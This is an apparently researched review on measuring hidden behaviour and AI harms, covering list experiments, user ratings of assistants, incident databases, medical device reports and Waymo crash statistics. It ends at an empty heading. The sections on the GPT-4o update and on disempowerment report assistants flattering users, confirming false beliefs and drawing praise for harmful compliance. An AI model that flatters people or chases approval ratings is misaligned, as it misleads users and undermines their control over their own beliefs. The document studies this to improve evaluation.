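*Hidden Topics* (2026) names two assumptions behind this method. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report the total honestly. The second assumption can fail at the ends of the scale. For example, someone for whom every statement is true can't report the full count without admitting to the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true or all false for the same person.

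List experiments need even larger samples than randomised response. With 2,000 employees and a standard deviation of about one in the counts, the standard error is roughly 4.6 points, so the 95% interval around the 10% estimate runs from about 1% to 19%.

### Tests against the truth

Researchers have often judged these methods by whether they produce more admissions than a direct question, which isn't a good test, because false positives also raise the number. A few studies have been able to compare the answers with the truth.

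In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro checked survey answers against the results of a 2011 Mississippi referendum on declaring that life begins at conception. They phoned people who, according to public records, had voted in that election. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong, because they expected many voters there to hide how they had voted. Official results showed that 65.3% had voted "no". The table gives the shares implied by the survey's raw answers, excluding people who didn't say how they voted.

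| Method | Estimated "no" vote |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% |
| List experiment | 44% |
| Randomised response (forced response with a coin) | 63% |
| Official result | 65% |

There are reasons to doubt the coin method's apparently excellent result. The rules told people to say "yes" if the coin landed heads or they had voted "yes", so saying "no" revealed a "no" vote, the answer people supposedly wanted to hide. In a practice question about whether they had voted at all, everyone should have said "yes", but about 8% said "no". If a similar share wrongly said "no" to the main question, the corrected estimate would be closer to 51%. Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for this pattern across counties and didn't find it, so it may not explain the result. Only about 5% of the people they tried to survey took part, so non-response could also have affected all three estimates.

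Official totals can't show whether mistakes in opposite directions have cancelled out, so researchers need to know the truth about individuals. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) got this information by giving people a chance to cheat. They analysed answers from 6,152 online workers, who could win $2 in one of two dice games and were later asked whether they had reported their result honestly.

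In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and then said whether they had been right. Researchers could not identify individual cheats, but only a sixth of predictions should have been correct by chance, and the excess showed that about 25% of players had cheated. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheats admitted it. Two forms of randomised response did little better. Under the crosswise model, almost 30% of the cheats admitted it, and the estimated cheating rate of about 15% was the closest to the true rate.

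But the crosswise model also classified 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. Since three-quarters of the players were honest, these false positives account for about eight of the 15 points, and real cheats for the other seven. We would expect that false positive rate if about a fifth of players had answered at random.

In the other game, players had to roll a six, and the website could see the roll. Only about 5% cheated. The direct question estimated this correctly, while the crosswise model overestimated it by eight percentage points. When asked directly, about 70% of the cheats admitted it, probably because they realised someone could check. The indirect methods got fewer admissions, although the differences were not clearly beyond chance. One explanation is that these methods protect people who lie as well as people who confess. An operator with logs may therefore get more honest answers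 by telling people it can check than by promising that it can't.

The crosswise model still has defenders. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity* (2020), Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch suspected that people misunderstood the task, so they tested more detailed instructions and comprehension checks. They argue in *More than random responding* (2022) that random answers don't explain all of the method's higher estimates. Anyone using an indirect method should at least include a question with a known answer, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did. If 8% of people get that question wrong, the method can't reliably measure a behaviour with a rate of 2%.

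### Hidden use of AI

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of a direct question and a list experiment with records of what people had done. The survey asked 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, with an interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, so there was no clear sign that anonymity made people more forthcoming.

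Sehgal and colleagues matched donated ChatGPT histories from a separate group of 408 workers to records of 712,930 submissions. They found that 68.4% of these workers had used ChatGPT's help at least once. This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's because all 408 workers used ChatGPT every week, while only 63% of the people surveyed did. But if the weekly users in the survey were like the donors, and nobody else surveyed had ever used AI, the true share would be 43%, three times the list experiment's estimate.

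That comparison probably overstates how much people hid. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and an automatic classifier decided which chats had helped with a study. One such chat was enough to count a donor as an AI user, so a single classifier error could mislabel an honest worker. Some workers may also have forgotten using ChatGPT once, two years earlier, which would explain why the list experiment hardly raised the figure. On the other hand, 76.5% of the donors also used other AI services more than once a month, and the histories didn't cover those, so they may have missed some AI use.

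The share of workers who have ever used AI is also a poor guide to how much research it affects. Only 1% of the submissions involved ChatGPT's help, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Asking people about their latest submission would come closer to measuring the rate per submission and rely less on memory. But Warner's method would be far too noisy to estimate a rate this low. With 2,000 people and the same spinner, its standard error would be about two percentage points, twice the rate itself.

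## What do users' ratings reveal about an AI assistant's errors and harms?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give an assistant's operator free labels, but users rarely press them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 software developers at Google used a coding assistant over nine weeks and rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues report in *From Metrics to Meaning* that users of an Amazon chatbot rated 58 of 1,413 answers in February and 212 of 6,616 in March. More than 80% of the ratings were negative in both months, but unhappy users may be more likely to click, so this figure may overstate the share of bad answers.

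With so few ratings, it can be hard to tell even whether a system has improved. Amazon updated its chatbot between the two months, and the positive share of all ratings fell from 17% to 15%. A regression on 134 of the ratings, adjusted for differences between users, suggested that the update raised the positive share by 16 percentage points. A third estimate of the effect, based on automatic quality scores, was minus 6 points.

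For the third estimate, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the rated answers to predict a rating from six automatic scores, such as how well an answer sticks to its sources, and applied it to a much larger sample of answers. They consider this estimate less biased than the regression, and it covers questions that nobody rated. But it assumes that answers with the same scores would get the same rating, whether or not a user chose to rate them. If unhappy users rate answers more often, the model's predicted ratings will be too negative. The number of questions also more than quadrupled between the two months, so users in March may have been asking about different things.

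### Feedback in users' own words

Users also react to an answer in their next message. Nam and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash classify the tone of every message that followed an answer from the coding assistant. It found a negative tone in about 7% of all turns and a positive one in 1%. Together, these were 13 times as many turns as the developers rated. The method can't cover the third of conversations in which the user wrote only one message.

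Two of the researchers checked a sample of the classifications by hand and agreed with 75% of them overall, including 85% of the negative ones, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. Mistakes about neutral messages matter most because so many messages were classified as neutral. If a quarter of all those messages really expressed approval or annoyance, the method missed feedback in about 19% of turns, more than twice the 8% in which it found some.

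Tone is also a narrow measure, because users can point out a fault politely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count a message as negative feedback if it corrects the assistant, rephrases the request or asks for something that was missing. A polite request to label the y-axis of a plot counts, because it implies that the first plot was incomplete. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, nearly all of it negative. That share probably overstates how common feedback is in ordinary use, since 75 of the conversations came from an earlier dataset in which every conversation contained some feedback.

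Liu and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find the feedback. It caught 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. For every 1,000 messages with feedback, it would flag about 590 messages, 360 of them correctly. A current model would probably do better, since two human annotators agreed fairly well on the same task.

But even perfect detection would measure only what users thought of the answers. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for going along with a harmful request. On average, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones.

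### Why more ratings don't settle the error rate

Suppose an assistant gives one answer in each of 1,000 conversations, and users give 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Even if every rating is accurate, the operator can't tell how many answers were good, because very different error rates could produce the same ratings.

| Good answers | Share of good answers rated | Share of bad answers rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
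|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 4% | 8% | 20 | 40 |
| 33% | 6% | 6% | 20 | 40 |

The last row is what the operator gets by taking the ratings at face value. It is correct only if users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers.

Let q be the share of good answers, and let κ be how many times as likely users are to rate a bad answer as a good one. Then

thumbs-down / thumbs-up = κ × (1 − q)/q

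In the example, the left side is 2, so q = κ/(κ + 2). If κ is 8, 80% of the answers were good, and if κ is 2, 50% were. Without any information about κ, the operator knows only that at least 20 answers were good and at least 40 were bad, so q could be anywhere from 2% to 96%.

Collecting more ratings doesn't narrow this range. With ten times the traffic, the operator would have 200 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, and the same rows would fit. Splitting the conversations by topic doesn't help either, because each topic adds two counts but three unknowns (the share of good answers and the two rating rates). Like post-stratification, weighting by topic can't correct for users rating bad answers more often than good ones within a topic.

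### Adding outside knowledge about who rates

The operator can estimate the error rate if it has some outside information about κ. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) presents a correction based on this idea. The method groups conversations by topic, then estimates the share of good answers and both rating rates for each topic. It uses a Bayesian model that lets topics with few ratings borrow information from the others.

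The model uses rough priors for how often users rate answers. Under these priors, users rate about 7% of good answers (typical range 4% to 11%) and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones (typical range 1.4 to 4.6). The prior on the share of answers that are good is weak.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored from 1 to 10. They counted answers that scored 7 or more as good, which was 62.5% of them. They then simulated users who rated between 2% and 12% of the good answers, depending on the topic. For each topic, they drew a value of κ between 1 and a maximum that they varied. The table shows the error, in percentage points, of each estimate of the share of good answers.

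| Maximum κ | Ratings at face value | Weighted by topic | Rating rates estimated without outside knowledge | Rating rates estimated with outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the raw ratings as 25 to 43 points, but the range in its detailed results starts at 2.5 points. With outside knowledge, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. In the main test, where the maximum κ was 10, the Bayesian models without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points, some too high and some too low. One of them estimated that 85% of the answers were good.

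The correction improved the estimate a lot when users were much more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. When they rated both equally often, the correction made the estimate much worse, because the model's prior led it to correct for a bias that wasn't there.

Even the successful estimates are imprecise. In the main test, the model estimated that 55% of answers were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated that test with 50 random sets of simulated users, and all 50 intervals contained the true share. But the intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, so an operator couldn't use them to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

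The simulation was also easier than real use. The simulated users rated 17% of answers in the main test, many times the share at Google or Amazon, and they never gave a thumbs-up to a bad answer. The method discarded 49% of the answers because their topics were too unusual to group, and a real assistant may well make more errors on unusual requests. The prior belief that users rate about 7% of good answers was exactly right on average, since 7% is the middle of the simulated range, and Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated it for the simulator.

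### Where the outside knowledge would come from

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can set the prior beliefs from their own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The counts alone don't reveal κ, so operators also have to guess the share of good answers, and they suggest 50%. They argue this isn't circular, because any share from 30% to 70% would lead to similar prior beliefs and the model allows for some error in them.

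The example with 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down shows the problem with this. If the operator guesses that half of the answers were good, it calculates a κ of 2, and putting that κ back into the formula gives 50% again. A guess of 80% gives a κ of 8, which leads back to 80%. The full model doesn't fix κ so rigidly, but its estimate still starts from the guess. It did well in the test partly because the true share of good answers, 62.5%, was not far from 50%.

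Even a rough estimate of κ, how many times as likely users are to rate a bad conversation as a good one, can be useful if it comes from outside the ratings themselves. In the earlier example of the assistant with a 2% error rate, users rated 1,380 bad conversations and 18,620 good ones, so 6.9% of the rated conversations were bad. Suppose the operator knows from similar products that κ is between 1.4 and 4.6. The formula then gives an error rate between 1.6% and 5.0%, which includes the true 2%. But published figures on feedback often give only the ratio of negative to positive ratings, which depends on how good the product is as well as on κ.

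The best source for the reporting rate is a random audit of the operator's own traffic, which here would show that users reported 6.9% of the errors. If thumbs-down double to 2,760 the next month and the reporting rate is unchanged, the error rate has risen to 4%. Ratings can therefore help track the error rate between audits, although any mistake in the audit carries over to the later estimates.

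Morandi and Viswanathan expect users' rating habits to stay the same from one model to the next as long as the buttons don't change. That assumption is risky because better models may make errors that are harder to notice. If a new model makes just as many errors but users notice only half as many, thumbs-down ratings will fall by half and the operator will wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

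### Harms that users like

So far the examples have assumed that users give bad answers a thumbs-down. For some harms, users do the opposite.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and decisions. They call this disempowerment potential and distinguish three forms:

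- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms a user's false or doubtful beliefs, for example that the government is following them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

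Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, reality distortion was the form most often rated severe, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different dataset of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This pattern held for all three forms and was consistent across subjects.

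They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still better than average. When users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that went against their own values, the ratings were substantially worse. These users often expressed regret, so they had noticed that something was wrong, whereas people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory usually haven't noticed a problem.

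The study doesn't prove that users prefer such answers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Users who feel supported may also be more likely to click thumbs-up, so the ratings could be high even if many others in the same situation were unhappy. The classifier was also imperfect. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's, but this counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, even though the cutoff for flagging a conversation falls between them.

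Whatever the reason for the thumbs-up, these conversations look better than average in the operator's ratings data. An operator who searched for this kind of harm by reading the worst-rated conversations first would therefore tend to reach them late.

Ratings can also misrepresent how fast a harm is spreading. In the rated data, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, particularly from about June. One of several possible reasons Sharma and colleagues give is that users had fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and another 4,000 are complaints about basic mistakes. If the model improves and those complaints halve, the total falls to 8,000, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 1% to 1.25% even though there are still only 100 such conversations.

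### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update of 25 April had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training favoured the kinds of answers users rated well. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

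User reactions didn't reveal the problem before the launch either. OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its offline evaluations of the model's behaviour also generally looked good. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the positive A/B results persuaded the company to go ahead.

Users complained about the flattery after the launch, possibly because a single flattering answer is pleasant, while a pattern of flattery becomes annoying or worrying only after many conversations. A complaint can describe the whole pattern, whereas a thumbs-up records the reaction to one answer. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

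This account comes from OpenAI itself, which was tentative about the cause. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and the company thought the changes might have caused the problem together. But its explanation fits the Claude study. If users rate some harmful answers well, training on their ratings can make those answers more common even as the ratings improve.

### Believed and measured benefits

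Users can also be wrong about whether an AI system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested this with 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was not, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

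The measured times were also self-reported, since the programmers recorded how long they spent on each task. But recording that time is much easier than estimating how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed. Becker and colleagues randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI, so they could estimate the time saved by comparing the recorded times. An operator that asks users whether its assistant saved them time is asking them to estimate the unobserved time themselves.

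The result applies to early-2025 tools, which have since improved a great deal, and repeating the experiment has proved difficult. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the first study, began a second in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 programmers who had returned from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

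METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the programmer submits only the other five, the experiment shows no benefit. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it covers only the tasks that people submit.

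In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents also estimated how much AI increased the value of their work, a measure that accounts for AI leading people to spend more time on unimportant tasks. Those median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

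METR doesn't treat these numbers as measurements. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it had no objective record to compare their answers with. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The true gain for the whole group could still be large. The 40-point gap from early 2025 can't correct the new figures because both the tools and the people are different.

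### Errors that automatic judges miss

Users sometimes know things that an automatic judge can't read in the transcript, such as that the code crashed when they ran it. Operators therefore have reason to use users' ratings, even though they are unreliable, rather than rely on automatic judges alone.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to use such feedback to improve a model. Users' comments on bad answers helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also had a stronger model write new versions of answers that users had criticised, either from scratch or using the criticism. On one dataset, an automatic scoring model scored the version that used the criticism higher in only 19% of comparisons. When the scoring model was also given the criticism, the figure rose to 48%, roughly a tie.

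In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that automatic judges make feedback look less useful than it is. They took 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained about an answer and asked two models to revise the answer, with and without the complaint. Another model checked whether each revision fixed the problem. The larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

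They then selected the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. The judge chose the fixed revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the other cases it chose the revision that still had the problem or declared a tie. In a related test on answers with deliberately inserted errors, the revisions made without feedback changed the style more and the content less, and the judge seemed to favor the style changes.

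The size of these effects is uncertain. The checking model judged a revision by whether it did what the complaint asked for, which favours revisions that used the complaint. On the real cases, its verdicts also agreed poorly with a human's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better on the inserted errors (0.81), and feedback helped there too, raising the share that the larger model fixed from 86% to 96%. The evidence that users notice errors that judges miss is therefore fairly good, even if the figures for real complaints are rough.

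The study also shows why operators can't measure errors by counting complaints. Before running the tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question. Only 48% of the complaints remained. One example they give of a complaint specific to the user comes from someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good. An operator who counted every complaint as an error would count about two errors for each real one and still miss those that nobody complained about.

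### Finding errors and measuring their rate

An operator can find errors quickly by reviewing conversations that received a thumbs-down. In a random audit of the assistant with a 2% error rate, reviewers read an average of 50 conversations for each error they find. If only half of the 1,380 conversations with a thumbs-down contain a real error, reviewers who read those instead need an average of two. The operator can widen the search to include messages with a negative tone and long conversations. At Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones.

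The same ratings add very little to an estimate of the error rate. If the operator trusts all 20,000 ratings completely and has experts check 1,000 of the 980,000 unrated conversations, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for a random audit that ignores the ratings. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 18,620 bad conversations that nobody rated.

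User complaints and random samples of conversations work better in sequence. If several users complain that the assistant invents court cases, for example, the operator can describe that error to an automatic judge and to its reviewers, then measure how often it occurs in a random sample of all conversations. Nam and colleagues likewise recommend their method for discovering problems rather than as a complete measure of satisfaction. Users may not complain about harms such as flattery and support for delusions, so reviewers also need to read conversations that users liked.

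## What can incident reports say about how often a system causes harm?

An operator can audit its own traffic, but regulators, customers and journalists usually can't. Most of what they know about a system's harms comes from incident reports, which users, companies or the press produce after something has gone wrong. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × harm rate × reporting rate

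Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, one conversation in 10,000 causes a serious harm, and somebody reports 5% of the harms. That makes 500 reports. If there are 1,000 the next month, the count alone doesn't show whether people used the chatbot twice as much, it caused serious harm twice as often, or a news story raised the share of harms reported to 10%.

Reporting rates can be very low. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites research from Hyderabad in which the police learned of 2.3% of the non-fatal road injuries that clinics treated without admitting the patient. If that share rose to 4.6% while the number of injuries stayed the same, the police count would double.

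### Databases of AI incidents

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, and a monitor run by the OECD. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the second. The sixfold gap in incidents reflects how the two collect and count events. Their definitions differ slightly, the AI Incident Database sometimes files a group of related events as one incident, and the OECD monitor sometimes records a broad news story as well as the separate events in it.

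The paper argues that under-reporting is so common that an incident database probably gives a reasonable lower bound on the number of harms, even if it counts some incidents twice. That is plausible, but the true number could be twice that bound or a thousand times it.

A company's size and fame both affect its incident count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. It warns that incident databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any of the listed companies it studied except Alphabet, Google's parent. But OpenAI also has a huge number of users and constant press attention, so we can't judge from its count whether its products are more harmful than a rival's.

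Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well press-based counts follow a more complete record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these reports with monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The correlation was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most. They also used the same rules to sort the months of each series into phases, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", and the phases matched barely more often than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.06).

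Some of this disagreement is noise, because the database never had more than four such incidents in a month and often had none. The database also includes a few incidents from outside California. But anyone who relied on it alone would have the same noisy data.

California also requires the companies to report their mileage once a year, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per mile. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with a constant rate, but they don't suggest that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

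Most AI systems have no measure of use equivalent to mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used as a substitute the number of stars that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months. The raw number of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after they adjusted for stars and media attention, the rise began in March 2022.

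That date is hard to interpret, because someone who stars a program may make no deepfakes or thousands, and the figure leaves out people who use commercial apps. Abraham and colleagues say that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, rather than risk. They conclude that current incident data can't provide exact likelihoods, and propose that panels of experts use the data to judge whether a harm is rare, spreading or established.

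### Reports about medical devices

In the US, makers of medical devices must by law tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries involving their devices, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices and found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023.

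They write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of these reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% looks too high, because the four largest product types in their own breakdown account for only 776 reports (82%). Most of the reports still involve just two products, a system that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319 reports) and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app (275).

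These two products may still be among the safest, since nobody knows how often people used them. If patients took 100 million readings with the glucose meter, its 275 reports would amount to fewer than three per million. A device with five reports in 10,000 uses would have a rate about 180 times as high. Babic and colleagues add that the makers of the two products may be more diligent about reporting.

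The reports also lack basic details: all 943 omit the location of the event, and 32% omit the date. Without locations, nobody can tell from them whether a model does worse in some hospitals than in others, which is one of the main worries about medical AI. The categories can also mislead. Two reports were classed as deaths, but the deaths they described were unrelated to the device.

Better forms would solve only part of this, because the FDA designed the system for hardware that breaks. Suppose a model misses 5% of tumours in most patients but 10% in one ethnic group. A doctor who discovers one missed tumour can't tell that misses are twice as common in that group, and may not regard a single miss as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's reporting categories don't cover problems like this or gradual changes in the patients a model serves.

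In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European regulators for entries on 903 AI devices, and compared the results with recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no entry in either source. The search relied on the names of devices and makers, so it may have missed some entries, but the absence of reports is still weak evidence that a device is safe. The presence of reports was more informative, because 27% of the 77 devices with an entry had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest.

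Devices without a clinical performance study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one (7.8% against 2.6%). This doesn't prove that the missing studies would have prevented the recalls. Recalls were also much more common for devices that combine software with hardware (12%) than for software alone (2%), so some may have concerned ordinary hardware faults. A recall rate is also a share of products, so it counts a recalled device once, however many patients it harmed.

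### Driverless cars and human drivers

The data on driverless cars are much better, because companies must report crashes and one company, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Human drivers are the natural comparison, but they report crashes under different rules.

In 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report any physical contact involving their automated cars. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, mentions fear of higher insurance premiums as one reason. About half of all crashes in the US, and a third of those with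 injuries, are never reported to the police.

*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), shows how much this matters. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles on public roads without a human driver, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. A naive comparison of these rates would make Waymo's cars appear to crash almost twice as often as people do.

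*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, is the best-known adjusted comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. One of its two adjustments for reporting adds an estimate of the crashes that people don't report. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, three happen for every two in the police records. In the IIHS data, this would raise the human rate of injury crashes from 1.49 to 2.2 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.28, so it would be 87% below the human rate instead of 81%.

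As Teoh and colleagues point out, this adjustment assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that companies have to report. Kusano and colleagues' other approach avoids this problem by counting only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those with a serious injury or an airbag deployment, but this leaves few crashes to count.

### The independent reanalysis

Teoh and colleagues adjusted the companies' reports for the comparison by removing crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

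1. They merged duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, and two that had no usable description. This left 736.
3. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's name on its side. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.
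4. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human. They divided the 64 by Waymo's mileage.

The result is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on two crashes.

The third step relies on judgement, but only a large error would reverse the result. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 of its 372 crashes would have to be reportable instead of 64. The federal data show signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. Even if the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes were counted, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

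The reanalysis is not fully independent, though, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the descriptions filed by all such companies, and compared the results with the boxes ticked on the same forms. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, the model classified 18% as too minor to report because the description never mentioned the airbag. The figure was 7.5% for crashes with an injury and 46% for crashes where the form named a police agency. Teoh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting every crash with an airbag deployment on the form, even if the description didn't mention it.

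Criteria that sound objective, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can also mislead. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Automated cars were towed more often because their owners tow any car that can't resume driving by itself, even after a light knock, not because the cars were more badly damaged.

Waymo's rate therefore changes by a factor of 17 depending on what counts as a crash. The last row of the table uses insurance data for a different set of 25.3 million miles, which Jang (2026) cites in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

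| What counts | Events per million Waymo miles |
|---|---|
| Any reported crash on a public road | 7.4 |
| Crashes a person would or might report | 1.28 |
| Crashes a person would clearly report | 0.50 |
| Insurance claims against Waymo | 0.43 |

None of these is the wrong figure, but each needs a human benchmark that uses the same rule.

Some of Waymo's 81% advantage in injury crashes comes from cars with nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty when they crashed, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one occupant. Empty cars are a real benefit to public health, but they aren't evidence of better driving.

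Deaths are still too rare to compare. The data include no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate of 0.022 per million miles we would expect only about one in 50 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

For other companies, even the basic crash rate is missing. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 reportable crashes without a human driver, compared with Waymo's 64. Teoh and colleagues had no comparable mileage for Cruise, so they couldn't tell whether its cars crashed more or less often than Waymo's. Federal rules don't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and had reached 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. A company with a bad crash rate would have less reason to publish its mileage, so the published rates probably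 make the industry look safer than it is.

### Estimating the errors that nobody reported

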